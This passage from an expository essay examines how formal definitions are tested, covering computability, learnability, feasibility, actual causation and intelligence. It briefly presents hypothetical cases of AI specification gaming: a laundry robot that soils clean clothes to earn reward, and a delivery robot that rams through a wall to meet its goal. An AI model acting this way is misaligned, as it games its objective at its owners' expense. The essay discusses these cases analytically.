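Cai and colleagues reach 1/2 with a simpler method, which moves down the list much more slowly. The learner always outputs the first unused string of its current guess, and considers further languages only after that guess has gone uncontradicted for a long time, with waiting times that grow exponentially. If the opponent lists a string outside the guess, the guess was too narrow and the learner loses that string, but such losses are so rare that their share of the list shrinks to zero. If the opponent must fix its order in advance, a learner that chooses at random can guarantee 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. Cai and colleagues also show that the learner can meet these guarantees for any finite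 number of orderings at once, which partly addresses the worry that density depends on whose idea of importance fixes the order.

A set can have high density and still have large gaps. For example, if we remove the numbers from 2ᵏ to 2ᵏ + k from the positive whole numbers for every k, the remaining set has density 1, but its gaps grow without limit. For the firm, one such gap might contain all the days with floods. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation*, therefore measure density in every long stretch of the language, with similar strings placed near each other. They prove that for some collections, every eventually valid learner leaves arbitrarily large stretches almost empty. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) finds a trade-off between languages in one such setting. If a learner guarantees density x when K is one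 particular language and y when K is any other, then x + y is at most 1/2.

When strings have positions in two or more dimensions, the new measure can be zero even if the collection contains only one language. The learner then knows K completely, so the zero can't be due to difficulty in learning. Kleinberg and Wei attribute it to the geometry of rectangular regions and use a modified measure, under which a learner can again guarantee almost 1/2 for certain collections.

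*Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (2026) relaxes the other half of the criterion. It lets the learner keep producing invalid strings forever and scores it on precision, the share of its output that is valid, and recall, the share of the language that it covers. This may be the more useful problem for the firm, because a person can discard an impossible day of traffic on sight but can't test a round on a flood that the generator never produces.

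## Testing a definition by proof

Gold, Valiant and Solomonoff each gave "learn" an exact meaning and proved theorems about it. Their theorems hold whether or not their definitions are good accounts of learning. A proof that a definition captures an informal concept would have to connect the two, which may seem impossible because the informal concept is vague.

Smith (2010), in *Squeezing arguments*, gives an example from the theory of computation. Suppose someone proposes that the computable functions are the primitive recursive ones, roughly those computable by programs that fix the length of every loop before it starts. Such programs always finish, and one can list them in order. Let g(n) be one more than the output of the nth program on input n. A clerk with enough paper can work out g(n) by finding the nth program, running it by hand and adding one. But for every n, g differs from the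 nth program's function at input n, so no program on the list computes g. The proposed definition therefore undergenerates, meaning that it leaves out a case that the concept covers.

Mathematicians accept this as a proof, although "computable" is an informal term. The same argument fails if the list also contains programs that run forever, because the clerk may then never finish running the nth program. Proof can therefore refute a definition, but confirming one is harder.

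### Independent definitions of computability

In 1928 David Hilbert asked for an effective method of deciding whether a formula of first-order logic is provable. First-order logic is the standard logic of "and", "not", "every" and "some", where "every" and "some" range over individual things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* describes an effective method as a finite list of exact instructions that a person can follow with pencil and paper, without insight, to reach the result in finitely many steps. Someone could prove that Hilbert's method exists by presenting it, but proving that it doesn't exist requires knowing what every possible method is like.

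Alonzo Church and Alan Turing both proved in 1936 that there is no such method, using definitions that looked very different. Church used functions whose values one can find by repeatedly substituting expressions for one another. Turing used an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Church and Stephen Kleene proved that Church's functions are the same as the recursive functions, which Kurt Gödel and Jacques Herbrand had defined separately. Turing proved that his machines compute the same functions as Church's definition. Later definitions also gave the same functions. The Church-Turing thesis is the claim that these functions include every function that an effective method can compute. The converse is easy, because a person can follow a Turing machine's program without any insight.

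So much agreement is unlikely to be an accident. But the equivalence theorems only compare exact definitions with each other, so the definitions could all leave out the same kind of computation. Church reported in 1935 that Gödel found Church's proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory", and Gödel seems to have accepted the thesis only after he saw Turing's version.

Turing's version included an analysis of what a person does when calculating. When a clerk adds 47 and 38, he looks at the 7 and the 8, writes 5, and remembers to carry 1. He then looks at the 4 and the 3 and writes 8. Turing assumed that every calculation is like this in the following ways:

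- The clerk can tell apart only finitely many symbols, since with infinitely many, some would differ too little to recognise.
- He sees only a limited number of squares of paper at once, and his next glance falls within a fixed distance of the last.
- He changes one square at a time.
- What he does next depends only on the symbols he sees and his state of mind, and only finitely many states of mind matter. For addition, two are enough: carrying and not carrying.

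A Turing machine can imitate any clerk who works this way. Unlike the equivalence theorems, this argument starts from the informal concept and gives a reason why no method could do more. The argument covers only people who work by rote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions an imaginary machine that does each step in half the time of the one before. It would complete infinitely many steps in a finite time and could determine whether any given program ever stops, which no Turing machine can do. It would not refute the thesis, because nobody could do its work with pencil and paper.

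Rescorla, in *Church’s Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability*, accepts the thesis but finds a gap in Turing's analysis. Turing machines work on marks, so applying them to numbers requires a notation that says which marks stand for which numbers. Suppose X is a set of numbers that no Turing machine can recognise in the usual notation. If rows with an even number of strokes stand for the members of X, and rows with an odd number stand for all other numbers, a machine can recognise X by checking whether the number of strokes is even. To rule out this notation, we have to require that people can compute which number a row stands for, which makes the definition of "compute" circular.

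Writing an ordinary number in the deviant notation requires already knowing whether it belongs to X, so the example gives no reason to doubt the thesis. It does show that an exact definition can depend on an informal choice about how to write the input. The difficulty of a planning problem also depends on how the input is written.

### Whether anyone can prove the Church-Turing thesis

Kleene thought nobody could prove the thesis, because the notion of an effective method is vague. Emil Post, another logician, objected that Church had presented a hypothesis as a definition, which would blind people to the need to keep testing it. Turing regarded all arguments for his thesis as appeals to intuition, and called a closely related claim "something between a theorem and a definition".

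In 2013 Saul Kripke argued that a proof is possible after all. In outline:

1. A computation is a deduction from its instructions. For example, "put 2 in r" and then "add 3 to r" imply that r is now 5.
2. First-order logic can express the steps of any mathematical argument. Kripke calls this Hilbert's thesis.
3. If a deduction in first-order logic is valid, it has a formal proof. This is Gödel's completeness theorem.
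4. A Turing machine can find every such formal proof, as Turing showed.
5. So a Turing machine can carry out every computation.

Steps 3 and 4 are theorems, but steps 1 and 2 concern informal notions. Kripke therefore derives one informal thesis from another, and his argument is only as convincing as Hilbert's thesis. Wilfried Sieg, and separately Nachum Dershowitz and Yuri Gurevich, proposed axioms for computation and derived the Church-Turing thesis from them. One can accept their derivations and still ask whether every effective method satisfies the axioms. Each of these arguments relies on a premise about the informal concept, so the dispute is partly over whether such an argument counts as a proof.

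### Kreisel's squeezing argument

An informal concept can lie between two exact ones. A man over seven feet is certainly tall and a man under five feet certainly isn't, but that doesn't settle whether a man of five foot ten is tall. In the 1960s the logician Georg Kreisel described a case in which a theorem shows that nothing falls between the two exact concepts.

His concept was logical validity. A statement is valid in his sense if it is true in every structure, meaning any collection of things with any interpretation of the non-logical words. "If some robot serves every street, then every street has a robot that serves it" is valid. The converse is not valid, because it is false when robots and streets are both interpreted as whole numbers and "x serves y" as "x is greater than y". Every number has a greater one, but no number is greater than all of them.

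Kreisel compared validity with two exact notions. A statement is derivable if a fixed system of formal rules proves it. It is true in all models if it is true in every structure whose objects form a set, in the sense of set theory. Validity also covers structures whose objects are too numerous to form a set, such as the structure containing all sets, so a statement might conceivably be true in every model and still not be valid.

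For statements of first-order logic, the argument has four lines:

1. If a statement is derivable, it is valid, because the axioms are true in every structure and the rules lead only from truths to truths.
2. If a statement is valid, it is true in all models, because models are structures.
3. If a statement is true in all models, it is derivable, by Gödel's completeness theorem.
4. So the derivable statements, the valid statements and the statements true in all models are the same.

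Structures too large to be sets therefore make no difference. If a statement is true in all models, it has a formal proof, and the proof guarantees that it is true in the larger structures too.

Line 3 is pure mathematics, and its proof needs only weak assumptions about sets. Lines 1 and 2 are the informal premises. *On the methodology of informal rigour* (Dean and Kurokawa, 2021) explains that Kreisel treated them as something like axioms for the informal notion. Smith's version makes line 2 even harder to reject by replacing "true in all models" with "has no counterexample in the whole numbers". Someone may be unsure how large a structure can be but can hardly deny that the whole numbers form a structure. The argument still works because the completeness theorem also holds in this stronger form.

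Critics accept Kreisel's squeezing argument but disagree about which concept of validity it applies to. The philosopher Hartry Field took it to be about our intuitive notion of validity. Smith replies that no such single notion exists. Ordinary usage doesn't settle whether everything follows from a contradiction, or whether "the cup contains some water" implies "the cup contains some H₂O molecules". Smith distinguishes three levels: a jumble of intuitions, a sharper but still informal concept, and an exact definition. Kreisel's argument leads from the second level to the third, but it cannot justify the choices logicians made in getting from the first to the second.

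John Etchemendy raises a related objection. He grants that for first-order logic the argument shows that the model-theoretic definition counts nothing as valid that isn't. But his notion of validity also covers everyday reasoning about necessity and knowledge, and the definition may leave out some of what is valid in that broader sense. Field objects that the argument gives no independent support to the claim that derivable statements are true, because line 1 already assumes that the rules are sound. Similarly, someone who rejects some classical rules will reject line 1. Stephen Read notes that such a person could run the same argument with their own rules if they had a matching completeness theorem. People with different notions of validity can therefore each use a squeezing argument to support their own, so a successful one doesn't show which notion to use.

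In *Squeezing Church's Thesis Again* (2010), Smith tries the same strategy on computability. The lower limit is easy, since every recursive function is computable. The upper limit has to be an exact condition that every step-by-step method certainly meets, and that implies the function it computes is recursive. Smith considers Turing's assumptions too strong, because people insert and discard pages as they calculate, while Turing's tape keeps its shape. Smith therefore looks for a looser condition.

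A designer can also put limits on "good round". Perhaps the firm is happy with every punctual round under 30 kilometres and with no round over 60. But no theorem will show that these two limits pick out the same rounds, because some punctual rounds are 40 kilometres long and fall between them.

### Equivalent definitions of learnability

Mathematicians can also test a definition by looking for an equivalent condition that seems to be about something else. The definition of PAC learning refers to random samples and small errors. Yet if we ignore computing time and a technical condition, we can tell whether a class of yes-or-no rules is PAC learnable without mentioning samples or errors.

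A class of rules shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling the points yes or no, some rule in the class gives exactly those labels. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters, or infinity if there is no largest.

Suppose the bridge on the robot's route closes once a day, so each rule is an interval of time. Intervals shatter any two times, because an interval can contain both, only the earlier, only the later, or neither. They cannot shatter three, because an interval that contains the first and the third also contains the second. Their VC dimension is therefore 2. The dimension is 2k if the bridge can close up to k times a day, and infinite if there is no limit on the number of closures.

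A class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. The two directions have different explanations:

- If the dimension is finite, the class can label a large sample in relatively few ways. Intervals can label 20 times in only 211 ways, out of 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible ones. In general the number grows only polynomially with the sample, so a refined version of the argument that counted the robot's 59,049 rules still works, although there are infinitely many intervals.
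- If the dimension is infinite, no sample size m is enough. Take 2m points that the class shatters, make them equally likely, and choose the right answer for each by tossing a coin. After m examples, the learner has not seen at least half of the points and can only guess their answers. Its expected error is at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so some rule in the class gives it an expected error that high.

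A second equivalence concerns how small the error has to be. A weak learner only has to do slightly better than guessing, for example by being wrong at most 40% of the time. Robert Schapire proved in 1990 that any class with an efficient weak learner also has an efficient strong one, which can make the error as small as anyone likes. His method trains three rules and takes a majority vote:

1. Train the first rule on ordinary examples.
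2. Train the second on a mixture of examples in which the first rule is right exactly half the time, so that the second has to learn something new.
3. Train the third on examples where the first two disagree.

If each rule has error at most p on its own examples, the vote has error at most 3p² − 2p³. For p = 0.4 this is 0.352. One can then treat the vote as a single rule and repeat the process. After five rounds the error is below 3%.

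The second and third rules are learned from artificial mixtures of examples that may never occur naturally. Schapire's proof works because a weak learner, by definition, succeeds on every probability distribution. The equivalence would fail without this requirement, even though it may have looked excessive in the definition of PAC learning.

These results show that the definition is robust. The same classes would have been learnable if researchers had asked for 40% error instead of arbitrarily small error, or had allowed noise as agnostic learning does, although the number of examples needed would have changed. But not all of these classes can be learned online. Intervals have a VC dimension of 2, yet an opponent who chooses the examples can force any learner to keep making mistakes. So whether the firm can rely on the theorem depends on how its examples arise.

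### Learning problems that the axioms do not settle

Shai Ben-David and colleagues published an opposite result in 2019. In their model, "estimating the maximum", the learner sees a random sample and must name a set from a given family whose probability is close to the highest possible. For example, suppose the points are the numbers from 0 to 1, the unknown distribution puts all its probability on a list of them, and the learner must name a finite set. Some finite set always has probability close to 1, and the learner has to use the sample to find one.

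If the points were whole numbers, the learner could name every number up to the largest in its sample. This method fails for the numbers from 0 to 1 because they cannot be listed. But suppose the continuum hypothesis is true, so that no infinite size lies between that of the whole numbers and that of the real numbers. The points can then be ordered so that those before any given point can be listed. The learner finds the latest point in its sample, takes a list of that point and all those before it, and names every entry up to the last one that is in the sample. This finite set contains the whole sample. Since two sample points determine the set, the fact that it also contains the rest of a large sample is strong evidence that it contains most of the probability.

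If there is one infinite size between those of the integers and the real numbers, the learner needs three such points, and so on. If there are infinitely many sizes in between, no fixed number of points is enough and the class is not learnable. The standard axioms of set theory (ZFC) can neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis, and they don't settle whether this class is learnable either.

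*A learning problem that is independent of the set theory ZFC axioms* (2017), the preprint of the result, concludes that no quantity like the VC dimension can characterise learnability in this model. One can check whether a class shatters some points by looking at finitely many points at a time, and the answer doesn't depend on how many real numbers there are. The preprint concedes that the problem may not arise in practice but takes it as a sign that definitions of this kind are not robust. Part of the trouble is that the definition accepts any mathematical function as a learner, even one that nobody could program.

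Taylor (2019), in *Learnability Can Be Independent of ZFC Axioms*, distinguishes this kind of independence from undecidability, which limits what programs can decide rather than what axioms can prove. *From Undecidability of Non-Triviality and Finiteness to Undecidability of Learnability* (2021) proves that learnability can also be undecidable in ordinary settings, including yes-or-no classification and online learning. In classification, a class is still learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, but no program can determine in general whether it is finite. This rarely matters in practice because designers usually choose a class they already know is learnable.

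### Polynomial time and feasible computation

Computer scientists have found it harder to define which computations are feasible. In 1965 Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds independently suggested polynomial time as the criterion. According to the Cobham-Edmonds thesis, the feasible decision problems are those in P, the class of problems that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time. In *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis*, Ladha, Luo and Tian (2026) examine whether the arguments for Turing's definition of computability can also support this definition of feasibility.

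They set two constraints on any explication of feasibility. Every feasible problem must be computable, and some computable problems must be infeasible. P meets both constraints, but so do many other classes, so the case for P has to rest mostly on more specific arguments.

One such argument is that P doesn't depend on the machine. A Turing machine with several tapes can check whether a word of n letters is a palindrome in about n steps, while a machine with one tape needs about n². So which problems can be solved in about n steps depends on the machine. But the usual models of computation can simulate each other with only a polynomial slowdown, so P contains the same problems in all of them. Cobham also described the functions computable in polynomial time without mentioning machines, by limiting how fast a recursively defined function can grow.

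Another argument is that combining feasible procedures should give a feasible procedure. Running an n²-step procedure at each step of another takes n⁴ steps, so a limit of n² would be too low. But five more rounds of such nesting lead from n⁴ to n¹²⁸, which is 10¹²⁸ steps for an input of length 10. The philosopher Michael Dummett raised a similar problem about feasible numbers: if n is feasible, then n + 1 seems to be feasible too, yet not every number can be. Ladha and colleagues reply to worries about large exponents by pointing out that exponents tend to fall once researchers find any polynomial method. For factoring polynomials, for example, the running time fell from about n⁸ to about n³. This tendency makes P more useful, but it concerns the problems people have studied rather than the meaning of "feasible".

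Ladha and colleagues then repeat Turing's analysis with a clerk who has only a feasible amount of time and paper. They obtain a Turing machine with a time limit, but nothing in the analysis shows that the limit must be polynomial. Turing originally needed only the distinction between finite and infinite, which is already precise. Ladha and colleagues' version of Kripke's argument also fails to show that feasible means polynomial, because the available theories of feasible reasoning already assume it.

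P also has rivals as a definition of efficient computation. The class BPP contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time if it may make random choices and has a small chance of error. BQP is the corresponding class for quantum computers. Rival definitions of computability turned out to be equivalent, but nobody knows whether BPP or BQP is larger than P. Researchers had a fast randomised test for prime numbers more than twenty years before they found a deterministic polynomial-time one. Quantum computers could factor large numbers in polynomial time, which no known algorithm for ordinary computers can do.

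Ladha and colleagues go further and argue that a conclusive case for P would have to settle whether P equals BPP, so nobody should expect one from philosophy alone. This seems too strong. Someone could argue convincingly that P captures what a clerk can feasibly do without flipping a coin, and that BPP captures what he can feasibly do with one, without knowing whether the coin lets him do more. Their argument works better against the claim that "feasible" has a single exact meaning even when coins aren't mentioned.

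The meaning of "feasible" also changes with the setting. Specialists who test properties of very large objects consider even reading the whole input infeasible. Many people would call it feasible to compute the nth Fibonacci number, where each number is the sum of the previous two, even though writing down the answer takes time exponential in the length of the input. If n has 30 binary digits, the answer can have hundreds of millions. Polynomial time also limits the worst case, and a method that is slow in the worst case may be fast on typical inputs.

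### What agreement can and cannot show

When independent definitions agree, a result proved with one of them is unlikely to depend on an arbitrary detail, even if nobody can prove that the definitions capture the informal concept. For example, Turing's proof that no machine can meet Hilbert's request does not depend on his choice of a tape. By contrast, an engineer who reads that a planning problem has no polynomial method should check whether this matches what she means by "infeasible" before she gives up on the problem.

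The more the definitions could have differed, the more their agreement supports each one. Suppose three engineers define a robot's best delivery round as the shortest, the quickest and the one that uses the least electricity. If the robot drives at a constant speed and uses the same amount of electricity per kilometre, the three definitions always choose the same round, because all of them depend only on distance. Any other definition based only on distance would share their flaw, which is that they ignore whether the parcels arrive by noon. To find out what is missing, the engineers would have to show the firm actual rounds and ask which ones it would accept.

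## Testing a definition against examples

A firm that cannot define a good delivery round can still tell whether it would accept most particular rounds. A designer can use such judgments to test a definition. She collects clear examples and clear non-examples of the informal concept, applies the definition to each, and checks whether the results match the judgments. A definition undergenerates if it excludes a clear example and overgenerates if it includes a clear non-example. If people are unsure about a case, the designer can choose whichever answer is most convenient.

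### Wrecking the building and storing a table

Suppose the door between rooms A and B is locked, but one of the robot's actions is to ram the wall. The robot can then pick up the parcel, ram the wall, drive through the gap and drop the parcel in B. This is a valid classical plan even if the building collapses afterwards, because the goal is only that the parcel ends up in B.

Whether this case is a counterexample depends on the concept being defined. If the concept is "plan", the definition is right to include the case, since a burglar's plan is still a plan. But someone defining "a plan the firm would accept" has to exclude it by adding an intact wall to the goal or attaching a large penalty to ramming the wall, and she can do this only for damage she has thought of.

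Other failures matter less. If the parcel is already in B, the definition counts an empty sequence of actions as a valid plan. Hardly anyone would call that a plan, but excluding it would only force programmers to handle this case separately. The definition also excludes some things that people ordinarily call plans, such as "Drive to B, and if the door is locked, ask the porter," because they are not fixed sequences of actions.

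In the PAC model, a robot can count as learning just by memorizing answers, without finding any pattern. The first time it meets each of the 1,024 kinds of day, it records whether the street was open. It looks up the answer when that kind of day recurs, and guesses on kinds it hasn't met. After enough days, the kinds it has never met are so rare that its error is below any limit the firm sets.

It is not always clear whether such cases count as learning. A child who has memorised the multiplication table up to ten has learned the table but not how to multiply. Yet the firm might be satisfied with a complete table, since the robot would then never meet a new kind of day. A designer who wants to exclude tables can require that the number of examples grow only polynomially with the number of features. With 30 features the table has about a billion entries, and each further feature doubles that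 number, so storing the table no longer qualifies as a general method. But this requirement only limits growth, so it does not rule out the table for ten features.

### Two rocks and a bottle

Philosophers and computer scientists have persistently applied the method of cases to actual causation, which is causation between particular events. An example is the claim that faulty brakes caused this accident, as opposed to the general claim that smoking causes cancer. A delivery robot that learns from its mistakes needs the concept to work out which of its decisions made a parcel late.

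Lawyers use a simple definition of causation called the but-for test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, uses a well-known story to explain why this is not enough. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it if she hadn't thrown. By the but-for test, her throw did not cause the bottle to shatter. We want to say that it did, so the test is too narrow.

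In 2001 the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition based on equations that describe how events depend on each other. For the bottle, the equations are:

- Suzy hits = Suzy throws
- Billy hits = Billy throws and Suzy does not hit
- Bottle shatters = Suzy hits or Billy hits

The idea is to apply the but-for test after changing something else in the story. If Billy doesn't throw, the bottle shatters exactly when Suzy throws, so her throw passes. But if we remove Suzy's throw instead, the bottle shatters exactly when Billy throws, so his throw would count as a cause too. Halpern and Pearl therefore added a condition. The effect must still happen when the cause is present and the change is in place, even if we return any of the remaining variables to their actual values. Billy's rock never actually hit the bottle, so we remove Suzy's throw, let Billy throw, and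 keep his rock from hitting. The bottle then stays whole, so Billy's throw fails the added condition.

The definition also requires that the cause and the effect both happened, and that the cause has no superfluous parts. Without the last requirement, if dropping a cigarette caused a fire, dropping it and sneezing would also count as a cause.

Mark Hopkins and Pearl soon found a case where this definition calls something a cause when it isn't. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots his own gun. A loads B's gun, but B doesn't shoot and C does. Loading B's gun made no difference, but the 2001 definition calls it a cause because the prisoner's death would depend on it if we changed the story so that B shoots and C doesn't. Halpern and Pearl's 2005 revision requires that, with the cause in place, the effect still happens even if we make only some of the changes.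 If we stop C from shooting but leave B as he was, the prisoner lives even though A loaded the gun, so the loading no longer counts as a cause.

More counterexamples followed. In one, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee, but the assassin has changed his mind and there is no poison. Most people would deny that the antidote caused the victim to survive. Under the 2005 definition it did, because survival would have depended on the antidote if there had been poison.

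This case is hard to repair because another case has the same form. The victim survives if there is an antidote or no poison, and a dry forest burns if lightning strikes or an arsonist drops a match. If the antidote is present and the poison absent, and the lightning strikes and the match falls, the two stories have the same equations with the same values. A definition that uses only the equations must treat the antidote and the lightning alike, yet many people would call only the lightning a cause. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, concluded that causation involves more than the equations and combined the definition with a theory of what normally happens. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) cites psychological work in which people's judgements of causation depended on what they considered normal or typical.

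In 2015 Halpern changed the definition itself so that we may no longer alter the rest of the story, only hold parts of it at the values they actually had. If Suzy doesn't throw and we hold fixed that Billy's rock doesn't hit, the bottle stays whole, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because without it the bottle shatters whatever else we hold fixed. This version is simpler because it doesn't need the additional conditions of 2001 and 2005, and checking it takes less computation. The antidote alone is no longer a cause. But when the lightning and the match would each have been enough, neither is a cause alone, and each is only part of a cause that consists of both.

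In *Actual Causality*, a review of Halpern's book of that name, Rosenberg and Glymour give a counterexample to the 2015 version of his definition. A gang leader orders his obedient gang to join him in shooting someone. They all fire at once, and any one shot would have killed the victim. Under this definition, only the leader caused the death, because nobody would have fired if he had not acted, whereas the victim would still have died if one follower had held his fire. The followers are not parts of a cause either, because the leader's act is enough and a cause may have no superfluous parts. Rosenberg and Glymour call this result morally intolerable, but they point out that the same answer is correct for a machine. If one stuck component makes another go wrong, and either fault would spoil the output, an engineer should replace the stuck one.

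The table shows which events count as causes under each definition:

| Event | Usual verdict | But-for | 2001 | 2005 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suzy's throw | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Billy's throw | no | no | no | no | no |
| Loading the gun that nobody fires | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Antidote without poison | no | no | yes | yes | only part of one |
| Lightning, when the match was enough | yes | no | yes | yes | only part of one |
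| An obedient follower's shot | yes | no | yes | yes | no |

A defender of the 2015 version can make the followers count as causes by describing the killing in more detail. Halpern does this for the forest fire by adding variables for whether the fire came from the lightning alone, the match alone, or both. In a gang with one follower, we can add a variable for whether only the leader's bullet hit, which is false in this case. If we hold that fixed and the follower doesn't shoot, the equations imply that the victim survives, so the follower's shot is a cause. But a modeller may then be able to add variables until she gets the answer she wants. In some models, the answer keeps alternating between yes and no as she adds more.

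Judgements of normality offer a similar freedom. To show that Suzy's throw is a cause, we imagine that she doesn't throw and that Billy throws and misses. Since Billy is a perfect shot, this is less normal than what happened, so Halpern's first rule for using normality excludes it, and Suzy's throw no longer counts as a cause. Halpern answers that the imagined situation isn't so abnormal after all, but Rosenberg and Glymour object that he seems to say so only because he needs it to be true. The rule gives the right answer about the antidote but may give the wrong one about Suzy and Billy, whose story showed the need for a better definition than the but-for test. One therefore has to recheck the old cases after each repair.

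### What a few stories can establish

Glymour, Danks and colleagues (2010), in *Actual Causation*, criticised the whole practice of testing definitions against examples. They argued that researchers generalise from their intuitions about a tiny fraction of the possible cases, and that cases with more causes create new puzzles. In one of their examples, five people vote on whether to stay at a campfire or go on a round-up. If the first two agree, their choice wins. If the last four agree and the first disagrees with them, the first decides. Otherwise the majority wins. The first two vote to go and the other three vote to stay, so all five go.

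Under the 2015 definition, the second person's vote did not cause this outcome. If she had voted to stay, the last four would have agreed with one another and the first would still have got his way. Halpern's intuition is that her vote was a cause, and he gets that answer by adding variables for which of the three rules applied. Many people will have no firm view, and this is only one possible voting rule. Five people can vote in 32 ways, so there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, rules for turning their votes into a decision. Even if we treat rules as the same when they differ only in the order of the voters or in which option is called yes, 616,126 remain.

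The best reply is that refuting a definition takes much less evidence than confirming it. One clear counterexample is enough, however few cases anyone has examined, and the loaded-gun example revealed a real mistake. Theorems also cover cases that nobody has examined. Halpern proves that any single event that passes the but-for test is a cause under all three of his definitions, and that any part of a cause under the 2015 version is a cause under the earlier two. He doesn't claim that his latest definition is the right one. He knows of no convincing way to argue that for any definition, and thinks one can at most show that a definition is useful. Researchers have used causal models to find the causes of software errors and to predict whom people will hold responsible.

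This reply justifies revising a definition in response to stories, but it doesn't justify trusting the definition in situations unlike those stories. So an engineer who wants to know which of the robot's thousand decisions made a parcel late should test the definition on late parcels.

### How much mismatch is acceptable

Zoologists kept a definition of fish that excludes whales, even though people had clearly counted whales as fish. P. F. Strawson objected that replacing an ordinary concept with an exact one changes the subject, and his objection applies whenever a definition is kept despite contradicting clear examples. In 1963 he compared the replacement to giving a physiology textbook to someone who says with a sigh that he wishes he understood the human heart. Carnap replied that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, which is useful for a hundred purposes, while an exact concept is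 like a microtome, which cuts very thin slices for the microscope.

Carnap's comparison is a good answer only if the person needed thin slices. He accepted a similar condition when he wrote that the new concepts should serve the same purposes as the ordinary concepts that created the puzzles. Strawson's objection is therefore best treated as a test that some explications pass and others fail. The 2015 definition of causation may help an engineer who has to repair a machine, but it would not answer a court's question about which members of the gang to convict.

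The number of mismatches therefore matters less than whether the purpose depends on them. Dutilh Novaes and Reck give the example of the usual first-order axioms for arithmetic. The axioms overgenerate, because they are true not only of the whole numbers but also of strange structures that contain additional "numbers". They also undergenerate, because they leave some truths of arithmetic unprovable. Mathematicians still find them adequate for many purposes. But in a success criterion for planning, one mismatch can be enough to matter. If ramming the wall is the way to meet the criterion that uses the fewest resources, a planner that minimizes resource use will choose it, even if almost every other valid plan is harmless.

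Dutilh Novaes and Reck think formalization should aim for some mismatch between the informal concept (the explicandum) and the precise one that replaces it (the explicatum). The explicatum has to be similar enough to the explicandum to be about the same thing. But it is fruitful only if it reveals something that the explicandum could not, so they conclude that the two must differ and that similarity and fruitfulness conflict. They call this the paradox of adequate formalization.

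A precise definition can make new proofs possible even if it covers the same cases as the informal concept. If the Church-Turing thesis is true, Turing's definition of computability covers the same functions as the informal concept, but he needed the exact definition to prove that the method Hilbert asked for does not exist.

One of their examples supports the same conclusion, although they don't claim that it is strictly an explication. The economist Orley Ashenfelter predicts the future prices of Bordeaux wines from the summer temperature, the rain at harvest and the previous winter's rainfall. His formula does much better than predictions based on the prices of the young wines, which largely reflect expert opinion. The formula is useful because its predictions differ from the experts', but both are predictions of the wines' future prices.

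Dutilh Novaes and Reck say in a footnote that by "mismatch" they mean a capacity to produce new knowledge, not directly a difference in concepts or meanings. That makes their premise more plausible, but such a mismatch need not conflict with similarity as Carnap described it. His requirement is only that people can use the explicatum in most of the old cases. The two do conflict when an ordinary word groups things that have little in common, as "fish" once did. "Learning" may be another such word, if finding a rule and acting well turn out to follow different laws.

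### Definitions of intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from informal definitions of intelligence and summarised them as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then made this exact. An environment μ is any computable process that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, where the rewards add up to at most 1. If V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of agent π in μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces μ, the agent's intelligence is

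Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all such environments. Simple environments count for more, as short programs do in Solomonoff's predictor.

The measure gives a low score, as expected, to a program that plays perfect chess and can do nothing else, because chess is only one environment among infinitely many. But this score depends on the programming language. Suppose the one-bit program 0 produces chess and every other program is an ordinary one with a 1 in front. Chess then has a weight of 1/2, and all other environments together have at most 1/2. The chess program now scores at least as high as any agent that gets no reward at chess, however capable that agent is elsewhere. Excluding such languages requires a criterion for which languages are natural, and the formula doesn't include one.

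Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, uses Carnap's four criteria to compare six definitions that might apply to both people and AI systems. One of them, from Edwin Boring, defines intelligence as what intelligence tests measure. This wrongly excludes infants, dogs and people who cannot read, because they are unable to take the tests. Boring knew that his definition was narrow but wanted a rigorous starting point. It has been fruitful for people, since those who do well on one part of a test tend to do well on the others. Chen argues that this pattern may not hold for machines, which can be built for the test or trained on material that resembles it. Testing a definition on people is therefore not enough if it is also meant for machines.

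Some of Chen's cases are less convincing. Chen argues against defining intelligence as the ability to maximise reward by describing a laundry robot that is rewarded for washing dirty clothes and so soils clean ones to wash them again. This may show only that someone chose the wrong reward, since the robot could be quite intelligent and still be useless to its owner. Chen also argues that judging reward at every step favours greedy agents over a child who waits for a second marshmallow, and that judging only the final outcome cannot separate foresight from luck. Legg and Hutter's measure largely avoids both problems because it counts the total reward and averages over chance and many environments.

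However, the measure does badly on testability, which Chen uses as a sign of fruitfulness, because no program can compute K(μ) in general. Carnap's own test of fruitfulness was whether a definition leads to general truths, and mathematicians can prove theorems about a quantity even if no program can compute it. So people who agree on the four criteria can still rank the same definitions differently.

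Chen prefers to define intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately combined with the ability to benefit from those predictions. Chen objects to definitions based on problem-solving because a man who controls a strong, fast robot from inside solves more problems than he could without it, although he is no more intelligent. The same example also counts against Chen's own definition, because the robot lets the man benefit more from his predictions. If he foresees a rockfall, for instance, the robot can carry him out of the way in time. To pass this test, the definition needs to distinguish benefits due to the mind from benefits due to the body.

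## How realistic a formal model has to be

Even with good definitions, a formal model can describe a world that doesn't exist. The model of the delivery robot's round, for instance, assumes that distances stay the same all day and that the robot never breaks down. Whether such falsehoods matter depends on what someone wants to do with the model:

- To predict behaviour, a model only has to give nearly correct answers. If last year's rounds averaged 5 km/h including stops, an engineer can predict finishing times from that speed, although the robot rarely drives at exactly 5 km/h.
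- To explain behaviour, a model has to include the actual causes. Umbrella sales may predict late parcels, but banning umbrellas would not make the parcels punctual.
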